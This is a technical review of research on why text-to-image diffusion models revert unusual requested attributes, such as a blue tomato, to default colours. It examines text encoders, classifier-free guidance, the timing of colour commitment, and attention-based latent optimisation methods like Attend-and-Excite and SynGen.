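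The end token's drawback is that it mixes everything in the prompt together. In *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) gave SDXL a prompt for a cat wearing sunglasses and a dog with a hat. The end and padding vectors alone produced images much like those from the full prompt. The vector for "dog" alone often produced a dog in sunglasses, so the encoder had already mixed the cat's sunglasses into that vector.

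Hu and colleagues' remedy adds the vectors for an object and its attributes, so that "dog" and "hat" share one vector. It also replaces the end and padding vectors with ones from a prompt that names only the objects. This second step could make the model ignore "blue" in "a blue tomato", because the same swap made Stable Diffusion 1.4 ignore unusual colours. Adding the vector for "blue" to the one for "tomato" might offset this, but they designed the method to stop attributes from going to the wrong object, not to overcome defaults.

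### Magnet's binding vectors

Zhuang and colleagues' method, Magnet, changes the vector for the object and leaves the end token and padding unchanged. It pushes the object's vector towards the requested attribute and away from attributes that belong to other objects in the prompt.

Take "a blue tomato and a yellow car", and let $F(\text{tomato}, P)$ be the vector for "tomato" when the encoder processes the short prompt $P$. The positive and negative binding vectors for the tomato are

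$$v^{\text{pos}} = F(\text{tomato}, \text{“blue tomato”}) - F(\text{tomato}, \text{“tomato”})$$

$$v^{\text{neg}} = F(\text{tomato}, \text{“yellow tomato”}) - F(\text{tomato}, \text{“tomato”})$$

Magnet then replaces the tomato's original vector $c$ with

$$\hat{c} = c + \alpha\, v^{\text{pos}} - \beta\, v^{\text{neg}}$$

The strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on $\omega$, the cosine similarity between the end token's vector and the last padding vector for "blue tomato":

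$$\alpha = e^{0.6-\omega}, \qquad \beta = 1-\omega^2$$

When $\omega$ falls from 0.8 to 0.5, $\alpha$ rises from 0.82 to 1.11 and $\beta$ from 0.36 to 0.75. Magnet therefore pushes harder when the padding is further from the end token. Zhuang and colleagues take this distance as a sign that the pairing is unusual.

The object itself was a poor source for these vectors. When the team estimated the blue direction from "banana" alone, the blue bananas were badly misshapen. They therefore find the five most similar objects in a list of 614 and average the difference that the colour makes to each. This helped, but it may work less well for objects with a default colour, since the objects most similar to a tomato may well be red too.

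A bigger problem is that the negative vectors cover only attributes named elsewhere in the prompt. The prompt "a blue tomato" therefore has no negative vector, and nothing in the formula pushes the tomato away from red. Subtracting the direction for "red tomato" would be a natural extension, but the method would first need a way to identify red as the usual color.

Magnet produced some unusual pairings that other methods missed, including a blue banana, and human raters found more of the requested attributes with it than without it. But Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that it still has trouble when an object, such as broccoli, is strongly biased towards one attribute.

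### Pictures from inside the encoder

A text encoder processes a prompt in layers, and the image generator normally receives only the last layer's output. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) generated images from earlier layers as well. For every fourth layer, they took all the vectors, applied the encoder's final normalisation step and passed the result to the unchanged image generator, using four seeds per prompt.

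The experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose text encoder is a version of CLIP, and DeepFloyd, which uses T5-XXL, a large language model trained only on text. In DeepFloyd, single objects usually appeared between encoder layers 4 and 16, and coloured objects between layers 16 and 20. Prompts with two coloured objects came out right only around layers 20 to 24. Earlier layers often gave the right objects and colours in the wrong combination, such as a picture with blue and pink but no blue rocket.

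When the final image was wrong, the images from earlier layers showed two patterns. For "a green cat and a blue rocket", some layers produced a green cat and others a blue rocket, but the last layer's image did not show both. For "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer.

The black bear, like the sunflower and the flamingo, could result from an override or a swap, because black is a usual colour for bears and also appears in the prompt. Toker and colleagues suggest that the two combine, and that "black" in the prompt makes the familiar phrase "black bear" more likely to override the requested attribute.

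To see how common each pattern was, they took prompts for two objects in different colours and kept those where at least 75% of the final images were wrong. They then checked whether each object appeared in its requested colour in at least one image from an earlier layer. For 40% of these failing prompts in DeepFloyd and 70% in Stable Diffusion, at least one object never appeared in its requested colour in the earlier images. For the rest, both objects did, though not necessarily in the same image.

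These are shares of the prompts that failed badly, not of all prompts. They are not override rates, because an object that was missing or took its neighbour's colour would count the same as one that kept its default. The colour experiment used only 80 prompts, so the number of failures must have been small.

The shares also don't show how often the encoder was at fault. Every image came from the same generator, so if the bear is never green, the encoder could have lost the colour or the generator could be unable to draw a green bear.

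Successes at earlier layers also don't necessarily mean that the encoder had the colour and then lost it, since extra attempts alone would produce some correct images. For simpler prompts, including those with one coloured object, about 80% of the failures had a correct image at some earlier layer. If each image had an independent one-in-six chance of being right, six earlier layers would give at least one correct image about two-thirds of the time. The effect of chance is probably smaller than that, because real layers are not independent and the first few rarely show anything useful. A fairer test would compare the earlier layers with the same number of extra seeds at the last layer.

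### T5 and other language models as encoders

Most of the evidence so far comes from CLIP, but many newer image models use a language model as their main text encoder. *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with different text encoders: FLUX.1 (T5-XXL), SANA (Google's language model Gemma) and a fast version of SDXL (CLIP). The researchers encoded the full prompt, kept the vectors for one word or phrase and replaced all the others with padding. The resulting image shows what information those vectors contain, at least as far as the generator can use it.

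In FLUX.1, the vector for each word or phrase mostly represented only that word or phrase. For "a green dog", the vector for "dog" showed no sign of green. Across 15,950 pairs of words or phrases from ordinary test prompts, one affected the image generated from the other only 11% of the time. That figure is approximate, because the VLM judge agreed with human raters on 81% of the cases they checked.

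On this evidence, T5 keeps the colour in "a green dog" but doesn't attach it to the dog, which happens only in the generator. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, by contrast, much of the colour's effect came through vectors that already combined it with the object. FLUX.1 could still produce a red tomato when the prompt asks for another colour, but the cause would more likely be how the generator combines the two words than the text encoder losing the colour.

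However, T5 doesn't always keep words separate. According to Kaplan and colleagues, *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that T5 can fuse several items into a single token in prompts about where objects are. Something similar might happen with some colours, but neither study measured this for objects with strong defaults.

The encoder can also get a word's meaning wrong. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts in which the model misread a word with two meanings, such as "bats" near a baseball stadium. In 93% of them, the misread word's vectors alone produced the wrong thing. Encoding the word separately and putting the result back into the prompt cut the error rate from 94% to 14% in the fast version of FLUX.1.

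That remedy probably wouldn't help a model draw a blue tomato. It removes the influence of other words, but "tomato" encoded on its own should still suggest a red one. Removing the noun may not be enough either, since Lei and colleagues gained little when they replaced objects' names with descriptions.

The most recent test, in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), used Qwen-Image, whose encoder is a vision-language model. This encoder takes text in chat format, so five extra tokens follow every prompt. Li, Li and colleagues studied these tokens, which could in principle collect the prompt's meaning because they come after it, as padding does in Stable Diffusion.

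The five vectors contain very little information about the requested attributes at the encoder's output. The team averaged each vector over 100 prompts and substituted the averages in 40 other prompts. Most of the images hardly changed, and their median similarity to the originals was 0.99. A few lost an attribute or even the whole object, but stronger classifier-free guidance mostly fixed those. The requested attributes must therefore be mainly in the vectors for the prompt's own words.

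The same five tokens become important inside the generator. When Li and colleagues stopped these tokens from taking information from the prompt's words, a requested apple still appeared, but it disappeared when the tokens couldn't take information from the image. This suggests that the prompt's meaning enters the image first and then passes to the five tokens, which later layers use to keep the object's identity stable. *Padding Tone* found something similar in FLUX.1, where the padding starts out almost empty but picks up visual information during generation.

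Li and colleagues tracked the object's identity, such as apple or banana, but not its colour. If these tokens picked up "apple" more reliably than "blue", they could reinforce the default colour even though the encoder had kept "blue", but this is a guess.

*Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) gives a more direct reason to think that newer encoders preserve unusual requests. It increases the variance of the text vectors, making them differ more from one another, just before the generator combines them with the image. When asked for a tiger-striped golden retriever, the model drew the stripes more clearly with this change, without any new text. The vectors must already have contained information about the stripes that the generator had not fully used.

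## Does the image generator pull back to the usual attribute?

Models can produce the usual colour even when the text encoder supplies the requested one, so at least part of the problem lies in the image generator. But there is little evidence that the generator turns a blue tomato back to red once the tomato has started to form. The evidence better fits a simpler explanation, in which the colour settles early, while the image is still mostly noise, and later steps mostly keep it.

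The best evidence that the generator matters comes from comparing seeds. A text encoder produces the same vectors every time it processes the same prompt, yet in the experiment by Mazur and colleagues, FLUX.1 could draw the requested colour with one seed and red with another. The vectors must have contained enough information for the right colour, unless the model sometimes draws such objects in that colour without being asked.

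### What ideal guidance would do

Classifier-free guidance should prevent overrides, because it amplifies the difference the prompt makes. In its formula, $\epsilon_\varnothing + \omega(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$, the scale $\omega$ multiplies the difference between the predictions for the real prompt and an empty one. At $\omega = 1$, the model uses its ordinary prediction for the prompt. One network can make both predictions because training randomly leaves out some captions, as *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) explains.

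In the ideal case, guidance changes the probability of an image $x$ to

$$\tilde p(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid \varnothing)\left(\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid \varnothing)}\right)^{\omega}$$

so images that the prompt makes more likely become more likely still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an empty prompt produces one blue tomato for every 199 red ones. The prompt "a blue tomato" without extra guidance produces one for every 19, the same 5% as in the earlier caption example. The prompt has multiplied the odds of blue by 199/19, or about 10.5. Ideal guidance applies that factor $\omega$ times:

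$$\text{odds of blue} = \frac{1}{199}\left(\frac{199}{19}\right)^{\omega}$$

This gives 36% blue tomatoes at $\omega = 2$ and 85% at $\omega = 3$. At $\omega = 7.5$, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, almost no tomatoes would be red.

Ideal guidance should therefore work even when the signal is weak, but not when it is missing. If the model ignored "blue" and read the prompt as "a tomato", guidance could even make the usual colour more likely. In the invented photographs used earlier to illustrate reporting bias, 1% of all tomatoes were blue, but only 0.3% of those whose captions omitted the colour. With those figures, ideal guidance at $\omega = 3$ would reduce blue tomatoes to about one in 4,000.

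If a model still draws red tomatoes at a high guidance scale, either the signal is missing or real guidance differs from the ideal.

### How real guidance differs

Real guidance differs from the ideal because it combines predictions about noisy images at every step rather than reweighting the finished images. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, showed that with guidance, neither DDPM nor DDIM, two standard ways of running a diffusion model, produces the ideal distribution. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) found a similar discrepancy in models that fill in masked tokens.

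*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry et al., 2024) proves that stronger guidance moves samples towards the edge of the range of images that fit the prompt. If the model's predictions contain any error, strong enough guidance pushes samples outside that range, which helps explain why images made with very strong guidance look distorted.

This doesn't show whether real guidance helps a blue tomato less than the ideal would, but the first few steps suggest why it might. The latent is then almost pure noise, so the network's best prediction is close to the average of all the images that fit the prompt, as *Semantic Detour Flow* (2026) points out. That average is a blurry, mostly red tomato for a prompt that yields 95% red tomatoes, and a blur of everything for an empty prompt. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the two, which points towards a red tomato. It could therefore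 start by pushing the image towards red even where the ideal formula favours blue.

*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) analyses a similar effect mathematically. In their model, a prompt has a common outcome and a rare one. Each has a basin of attraction, meaning a set of latents from which generation always ends in that outcome. Strong early guidance pulls latents towards a magnified average that lies nearer the common outcome, so fewer latents enter the rare outcome's basin. Guidance doesn't change the basins, and in the last steps it only makes images with the same outcome more alike.

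However, even ideal guidance would make the rare outcome rarer in this model, because Jin and colleagues assume that an empty prompt favours neither outcome. At $\omega = 3$, odds of 1 to 19 would fall to 1 to 6,859, whereas in the tomato example they rose to almost 6 to 1. They rose there only because the empty prompt favours red tomatoes even more strongly than the real prompt does.

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the empty-prompt prediction is usually a crude approximation, since images generated without a prompt are much worse than those generated with one. It may be too crude to reflect that tomatoes are usually red, in which case guidance would have no default to push away from. That would be a good reason to replace the empty prompt with one that names the default, as some remedies do,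 but the two studies did not test prompts for unusual colours.

Jin and colleagues tested their theory on images. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong early guidance gave mostly rooms with large windows and cool tones. Weaker early guidance gave more varied layouts and colours.

Simply raising the guidance scale also has drawbacks. With ten denoising steps, going from $\omega = 3$ to $\omega = 9$ doubled the images' colour saturation, from 0.28 to 0.57, and cut their score on ImageReward, a measure trained on human preferences, from 0.89 to 0.22.

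### The missing train

The other possibility is that the text vectors carry a poor signal. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach this conclusion about missing objects, a different failure from overrides, in *Decoding Correlation-Induced Misalignment in the Stable Diffusion Workflow for Text-to-Image Generation*. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew both objects for "an old train with rusty tracks" but left out the train for "rusty tracks with an old train". It could draw the train and the tracks from separate prompts, so the researchers attribute the omission to the text encoder rather than the generator.

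They then examined self-attention in CLIP's text encoder, which controls how much each word's vector takes from the words before it. In the failed prompt, the vector for "train" drew more on "tracks" (a weight of 0.061) than on "train" itself (0.055). In the successful prompt, the vector for "tracks" drew less on "train" (0.044) than on "tracks" itself (0.077). The generator's cross-attention maps for the two words were also almost identical in the failed image, so the train never got its own region.

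The effect of word order is good evidence that the encoder matters, because the generator's weights and the meaning of the prompt stayed the same. The test with separate prompts is much weaker evidence that the generator is not at fault, because a model may be able to draw tomatoes and blue objects separately and still be unable to draw a blue tomato.

To correct this, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder's last self-attention layer to reduce the largest weight that the missing object's vector gives to an earlier word. During generation, the fine-tuned encoder encodes the prompt for $\epsilon_c$, and the original encoder encodes the empty prompt for $\epsilon_\varnothing$.

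They tested this on 30 prompts with 50 images each. BERTScore, which here compares the prompt with a VLM's description of the image, rose from 75.74 to 76.35. FID, which here measures the distance from a set of hand-picked correct images (lower is better), fell from 290.57 to 243.11. In a separate test, people rated how well the images matched the prompts at 3.60 out of 5, compared with 1.86 for the original model.

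The gain in BERTScore is small. The ratings show a clear improvement, but they cover only 30 comparisons and leave out Attend-and-Excite, which came second on both automatic scores.

The same correction could make overrides worse. In "a blue tomato", "tomato" probably draws more on "blue" than on any other earlier word, so the training would weaken the connection that the prompt needs.

### When the colour settles

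Researchers can change the prompt partway through generation to find out when an attribute settles. If the finished image still has the first prompt's colour, the colour had settled before the change.

*An Image is Worth Multiple Words* (2023) used this kind of test and found that the layout settles at the very start, colour and style in the early stages, and the object's identity in the middle. *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) used three prompts in turn with the same starting noise. The first determined the layout, the second the shapes of the objects, and the third fine details such as texture. For example, the method could keep the layout of a picture of two balls on a street, replace the balls with mugs, and give the mugs a metal surface.

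An unusual colour may therefore have to take effect earlier than an unusual texture. One explanation, from *Exploring Diffusion Time-steps for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2024), is that noise hides small differences between images before it hides large ones. Changing a tomato from red to blue greatly alters every pixel of its skin, so the difference stays visible under more noise than a fine change in texture would. Generation runs from high noise to low, so large differences appear first.

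The order varies between kinds of model. *ATLAS* (2026) switched prompts in an autoregressive model that builds an image at increasingly fine scales. When the switch came after the first scale, the finished image looked more like the second prompt's image, but when it came after the third, both colour and texture were closer to the first's. The test used ten pairs of prompts for each attribute.

The prompt's influence also fades early. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) found that the information in CLIP's end token enters the image during the first few of 50 steps. This matters for unusual colours because much of their effect in Stable Diffusion 1.4 came through the end token and padding. *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* (2026) reports that switching prompts halfway through generation has little effect in SDXL because the image is by then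 about 90% committed to the first prompt.

Mazur and colleagues made a similar measurement in the fast, four-step version of FLUX.1, tracing how much of the activity of 20 internal features came from the text stream rather than the image stream. The text's share fell from 89.9% in the first step to 5.4% in the last. In the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3.5, it was still about 36% at the end. If a FLUX.1 image is already turning red after the first step or two, the word "blue" has little influence left to correct it.

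Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, tracked colour directly in the 50-step version of FLUX.1. They encoded 400 plain coloured images and found that three directions in the latent, corresponding roughly to hue, saturation and lightness, accounted for all the variation between them. They then followed the latents along these directions while the model generated "yellow and blue checkered tiles". All the patches started near grey and moved smoothly towards their final colours from the early steps, and their colours were fixed by the late steps.

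Other studies describe a much more sudden change. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) restarted generation from intermediate points and measured how often the finished image contained a given feature. The probability rose rapidly over a short interval of steps. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) proved that such intervals exist when the images fall into well-separated groups.

These findings are compatible because a latent can drift smoothly towards blue while the probability of a blue result jumps. But none of these studies measured when the colour settles for an object with a strong default colour, such as a tomato. Tiles can be any colour, so the result for tiles may not apply to such objects.

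### The effect of the starting noise

If colour settles this early, the starting noise should have a large effect on it. A deterministic sampler adds no new noise along the way, so the seed and prompt fix the result completely. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives a simple example with two possible outcomes. The starting point determines the outcome when sampling is deterministic, but when sampling is random, the outcome stays open until a particular interval of steps.

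Pfrommer and colleagues measured how the outcomes for one prompt vary with the starting noise. They chose prompts with two likely outcomes, such as a flower in one of two colours, and used FLUX.2-klein-base-9B to generate images from the same 512 noises at each of five guidance scales from 1 to 12. A VLM judge classified the images.

To predict which outcome guidance would favour, they removed the coarse patterns from the starting noise and kept the fine ones, which produced typical, centred compositions. For prompts whose images split almost evenly between two outcomes at $\omega = 1$, the outcome shown in these compositions became more common as guidance increased. Some images still showed the other outcome at the highest scale.

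This is good evidence that guidance can favour one colour over another for the same prompt, but the published examples with a nearly even split are the five with the largest shifts, so they exaggerate the typical effect. The team also excluded prompts whose less common outcome appeared in under 15% of the images. A prompt that produced blue tomatoes in 5% of images would have been excluded, so the experiment can't show what guidance does to a colour that is already rare.

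### "Attractors" without a measured pull

Some papers describe the default as an attractor, which suggests that an image moving towards the requested attribute gets pulled back. Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, write that rare prompts drift towards "implicit attractors" in video models. But their "counterfactual attractor" is a second prompt, in which a language model has replaced the rare part with something common, such as changing "a snowy beach" to "a tropical beach".

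Videos from the common prompt closely matched those from the original rare prompt. This shows that the model produced the usual scene instead of the requested one, but not how that happened. The model could have started with a snowy beach and changed it to a tropical one, or produced a tropical beach from the start.

To detect a pull, researchers would need to push a half-finished latent towards blue, let generation continue normally and check whether the tomato turned red again. Jin and colleagues ran a similar test using small random changes. The images they had nudged apart ended up more alike when guidance was strong in the late steps than when it stayed weak. This is a pull, but it acted on fine details such as the shapes of cars in a city scene.

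*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) looked for a generator's own bias by comparing a model with its training data, a set of small images in ten classes. The model settled on a class as the data predicted, except that it drew some classes too often and others too rarely, partly because of the sampling procedure. A generator can therefore shift the proportions somewhat, but these classes were equally common in the training data, so the result doesn't show whether a generator pulls towards the usual.

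The most relevant evidence on colour suggests that any pull is weak enough to overcome. In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered FLUX's latents towards a requested colour during generation. Accuracy rose from 5.86% to 81.20% on one set of GenColorBench prompts that give colours as numerical codes. Most of the colours lasted until the finished image, which shows that the decoder could produce them. But that average combines objects with and without a usual colour, so bananas and tomatoes might still be harder to recolour than shirts. Some pull is likely, since editing a model's cross-attention weights can change its defaults, which suggests that the generator stores part of them.

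## Does optimising the latent during generation bring the attribute back?

Latent optimisation can push an object towards an unusual colour if the loss measures colour, but the best-known methods measure attention instead. These methods restore missing objects and help keep two objects' colours from mixing. They are much less suited to overriding an object's usual colour, because a red tomato can fully satisfy their losses even when the prompt asks for a blue one.

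### How latent optimisation works

Chefer and colleagues introduced the approach with Attend-and-Excite. Latent optimisation corrects the latent within a denoising step, before the program removes any noise:

1. The program runs the network on the current latent and reads the cross-attention maps.
2. It computes a loss from the maps. The loss is low when the maps have the desired pattern.
3. It works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which shows how a small change to each of the latent's 16,384 numbers would affect the loss.
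4. It moves the latent a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. It runs the network again on the corrected latent and removes noise as usual.

Step 4 is

$$z'_t = z_t - \alpha_t \nabla_{z_t} L$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\alpha_t$ sets the size of the move. The network's weights never change.

Optimising the latent roughly doubles the generation time. On the same hardware, Rassin and colleagues measured 4 seconds per image for Stable Diffusion, 8.8 for Attend-and-Excite and 9.8 for their own method, SynGen.

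Both methods correct the latent only during the first 25 of 50 steps. Chefer and colleagues stop there because later steps no longer move objects. Rassin and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 steps of correction. Colours still leaked when they used too few, and more images were blurred when they used all 50.

### Three losses that measure attention

Attend-and-Excite requires every named object to have at least one part of the image that draws strongly on its word. For each object word $s$, the program takes its map $A^s$, a grid of 16 by 16 patches, and finds the highest value. The object with the lowest peak determines the loss:

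$$L = \max_{s}\left(1 - \max_{p} A^s_p\right)$$

Here $p$ runs over the patches. For "a lion with a crown", suppose the lion's peak is 0.7 and the crown's is 0.2. The loss is then 0.8, and the correction strengthens the crown. If the crown's peak later overtakes the lion's, the next correction strengthens the lion.

The program blurs each map slightly before finding its peak. Without the blur, a single strong patch could satisfy the loss even if the image contained only a fragment of the object, such as a silhouette that resembles part of an animal. At steps 0, 10 and 20, the program also repeats the correction until every object's peak reaches 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. The threshold rises gradually because too many corrections can produce a latent unlike those the network was trained on, which makes the image incoherent.

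This loss has no term for attributes. Chefer and colleagues expect colours to improve indirectly: the vector for "cat" contains some information about "blue", so if the cat appears, it should also be blue.

SynGen deals with attributes explicitly. A grammar parser first finds which adjectives describe which nouns. The loss then rewards maps that coincide for an adjective and its noun and differ for unrelated words. To compare two maps, the program divides each by its sum, so that its values add up to one, and computes

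$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_p A_p \log\frac{A_p}{B_p} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_p B_p \log\frac{B_p}{A_p}$$

This distance is zero when the maps are identical and grows as they diverge. The loss adds up the distances between each adjective $m$ and its noun $n$, and subtracts their average distance from the set $U$ of words outside that noun's group:

$$L = \sum_{(m,n)} \left[ d(A_m, A_n) - \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \frac{d(A_m,A_u) + d(A_u,A_n)}{2} \right]$$

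For "a red crown and a golden strawberry", the correction moves the map for "red" onto the crown and away from the strawberry. In Rassin and colleagues' example, the four maps start out intertwined, separate over the first 25 steps and stay separate after the corrections stop.

Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues, in *A-STAR*, use two other losses. The segregation loss discourages overlap between the maps of different concepts $m$ and $n$, such as a bear and a turtle:

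$$L_{\text{seg}} = \sum_{m>n} \frac{\sum_p \min(A^m_p, A^n_p)}{\sum_p (A^m_p + A^n_p)}$$

Each term is zero when the maps don't overlap and one half when they are identical. The retention loss deals with concepts that have strong maps in the first few steps but fade later. At each step, the program marks the patches where a concept's map is strong, which gives a mask $B^m$. In the next step, it rewards overlap between the new map and that mask:

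$$L_{\text{ret}} = \sum_m \left[1 - \frac{\sum_p \min(A^m_p, B^m_p)}{\sum_p (A^m_p + B^m_p)}\right]$$

Without these losses, Stable Diffusion left out the cat or the dog for more than 80% of seeds when the prompt was "a cat and a dog". Agarwal and colleagues then asked 26 people which method's images best represented each of 15 prompts. They chose A-STAR 79% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of prompt, and Attend-and-Excite 3% to 14%. A-STAR's lead was much smaller when the prompts were compared automatically with captions of the images, such as 0.82 against 0.80 for pairs of animals. Fifteen prompts are too few to settle the size of the advantage, and participants were not asked about colours separately.

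### What happens with a blue tomato

Suppose a prompt asks for "a blue tomato" and the model is drawing a red one. Attend-and-Excite's loss measures only attention to the word "tomato", because the tomato is the only object in the prompt. The part of the image showing the red tomato already attends strongly to that word, so the loss is low. Any further correction strengthens the tomato, whatever its colour.

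Adding "blue" to the list of words would not fix this. The weights for all the words in a patch add up to at most one, so "blue" and "tomato" cannot both reach 0.8 there. Satisfying the loss would require one patch dominated by "blue" and another by "tomato", which a red tomato on a blue plate could provide.

The tomato can be red even when its attention map coincides perfectly with the map for "blue", so SynGen can fail too, although moving the "blue" map onto the tomato seems more promising. The comparison also ignores how strong the attention is, because the program divides each map by its sum. If every patch of the tomato gives a weight of 0.6 to "tomato" and 0.01 to "blue", and the rest of the image gives none to either, the divided maps are identical and their distance is zero, even though the tomato patches barely attend to "blue".

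Even strong attention to "blue" would not guarantee the colour. Attention brings information from the word into the tomato's region, but the network's later layers still have to turn that information into blue skin. The part of the loss that separates the attention maps of unrelated words doesn't help either. The only other word in the prompt is "a", and since "red" isn't in the prompt, it has no map to separate from the map for "blue".

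A-STAR's segregation loss is zero when the prompt has a single object, because there is no pair to separate. The retention loss keeps the tomato in the same place, whatever its colour. If a user listed "blue" as a second concept, the segregation loss would do harm by pushing "blue" away from the tomato.

An attention loss could still help with overrides that occur together with leakage, as in the earlier example of a model that misses the prompt's grammar. If the attention map for "blue" covers the plate and misses the tomato, SynGen's correction could bring the colour information to the tomato. It would do little when the map already covers the tomato and the model draws it red anyway.

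Attend-and-Excite might help by strengthening attention to "tomato", whose vector contains a trace of "blue". But this could also make things worse by taking attention away from the end token and padding, which seemed to carry most of the information about an unusual colour in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Neither effect has been tested directly.

Rassin and colleagues report that SynGen overcomes what they call "entity entanglement", and they give red tomatoes as an example of the problem. Their evidence comes from the prompt "a blue and white dog sleeps in front of a black door", for which the other methods drew a black and white dog. They attribute the black to the usual colouring of dogs. But it could also have come from the door, in which case SynGen succeeded at binding, that is, matching each colour to the right object.

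### What human raters found with SynGen

Raters checked SynGen's images on three sets of prompts. The simplest set, from the Attend-and-Excite study, has 177 prompts such as "a pink clock and a brown chair". The second has 200 prompts sampled from those Rassin and colleagues wrote with uncommon modifiers, such as "a pink spotted panda". The third has 200 sampled from ABC-6K, a collection of ordinary image captions with at least two colour words, plus versions with the colours swapped. The table gives percentages, and an attribute counts in both of the first two columns if it appears on its own object and on something else.

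| Prompts | Method | Attribute on the right object | Attribute on something else | Objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 59.1 | 68.6 | 20.6 |
| Simple | Attend-and-Excite | 81.9 | 63.8 | 1.4 |
| Simple | SynGen | 94.8 | 23.8 | 2.8 |
| Uncommon modifiers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 47.8 | 30.4 | 26.2 |
| Uncommon modifiers | Attend-and-Excite | 52.5 | 31.6 | 10.8 |
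| Uncommon modifiers | SynGen | 74.9 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
| ABC-6K captions | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 52.7 | 27.2 | 36.6 |
| ABC-6K captions | Attend-and-Excite | 56.3 | 26.4 | 33.2 |
| ABC-6K captions | SynGen | 63.7 | 14.4 | 34.4 |

SynGen put more attributes on the right object in all three sets and sharply reduced leakage and swaps. Attend-and-Excite was slightly better at preventing missing objects but barely reduced misplaced attributes. These differences match what each method's loss measures.

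The results for uncommon modifiers are the most relevant to overrides, although they don't count overrides separately. Between 22% and 52% of the attributes appeared nowhere in the image with Stable Diffusion, and between 6% and 25% with SynGen, depending on how much the first two columns overlap. SynGen probably made some neglected attributes appear, but part of the gain must come from objects that Stable Diffusion had left out.

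The prompts also mix objects that have a strong default colour with objects that don't. Only four of the 38 kinds of object are fruit (apples, tomatoes, bananas and strawberries), and many of the others, such as chairs, cars and backpacks, have no strong default colour. Rassin and colleagues did compare the methods separately on prompts that contradict a usual attribute, such as "a purple strawberry". But they used votes for the image that best matched the prompt, and an image can win such a vote without showing a purple strawberry.

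When raters voted on which image best matched a prompt with uncommon modifiers, SynGen won 25% of the votes, Attend-and-Excite won 13%, and plain Stable Diffusion won 4%. For 54% of the prompts, no method won a majority.

Raters also compared SynGen's full loss with each of its two parts alone and with uncorrected Stable Diffusion, on 100 of the prompts with uncommon modifiers. The full loss gave the best match for 27 prompts, uncorrected Stable Diffusion for 4, the part that separates unrelated words for 3, and the part that brings adjectives and nouns together for none. The remaining 66 had no majority winner.

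This is discouraging for "a blue tomato", because when a prompt has only one object, little applies except the part that brought no improvement. However, the test used prompts with several objects, so it is only indirect evidence.

When the raters judged visual appeal instead, the full loss won 22 prompts, fewer than uncorrected Stable Diffusion (28) or the separating part alone (35). Rassin and colleagues found that the separating part can become so large that it pushes the latent too far from the training data, especially when the prompt contains many attributes. The resulting images are blurred or incoherent.

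### More objects, but not many more correct colours

Zhuang and colleagues compared Attend-and-Excite with Magnet, their method that changes the text vectors instead of the latent. They generated ten images for each of 240 prompts from the CC-500 dataset. Each prompt named two objects and gave a colour for each. Human raters counted how many objects appeared and how many had the correct colour.

| Method | Objects present | Correct colour among those present | Present and correct, approximate | Time in seconds | Memory in GB |
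|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 65.8% | 59.1% | 39% | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 84.6% | 66.2% | 56% | 13.4 | 15.6 |
| Magnet | 68.6% | 74.0% | 51% | 6.8 | 6.5 |

Attend-and-Excite raised the share of requested objects that appeared by almost 19 percentage points, but the colour score by only 7. When an object did appear, Magnet was better than Attend-and-Excite at giving it the right colour.

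However, the colour score covers only the objects that appeared, since Magnet's 74.0% could not otherwise be higher than its 68.6% for objects present. Multiplying the two scores gives the approximate share of all requested objects that appeared in the right colour. By that measure, Attend-and-Excite is slightly ahead of Magnet because it draws more objects. Magnet is still the better choice for a prompt with one object that the model draws reliably, since there is no missing object to recover.

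Attend-and-Excite took twice as long as Stable Diffusion and used about two and a half times as much memory. Zhuang and colleagues also found strong visual artefacts in some of its images, including one of a green apple, which they attribute to excessive optimisation of the latent. Attend-and-Excite can be combined with Magnet, because Magnet changes the text vectors and Attend-and-Excite changes the latent. With Magnet's text vectors, Attend-and-Excite's loss started lower, and some images had fewer artefacts.

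Most CC-500 prompts are not rare pairs. A red chair and a blue cup, for instance, have no strong default colours to overcome, so the dataset tests binding more than overrides. When Zhuang and colleagues asked for a blue banana, the older methods drew a yellow one. This is a single example, but of a failure that the loss in Attend-and-Excite can't detect.

Later work improved on Attend-and-Excite mainly at its original task. In *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem*, Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2024) tested three possible reasons why an object goes missing: its word receives too little attention, its attention is too spread out, or its attention map overlaps with another object's. Of the three, overlap best predicted missing objects in images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from 190 two-object prompts.

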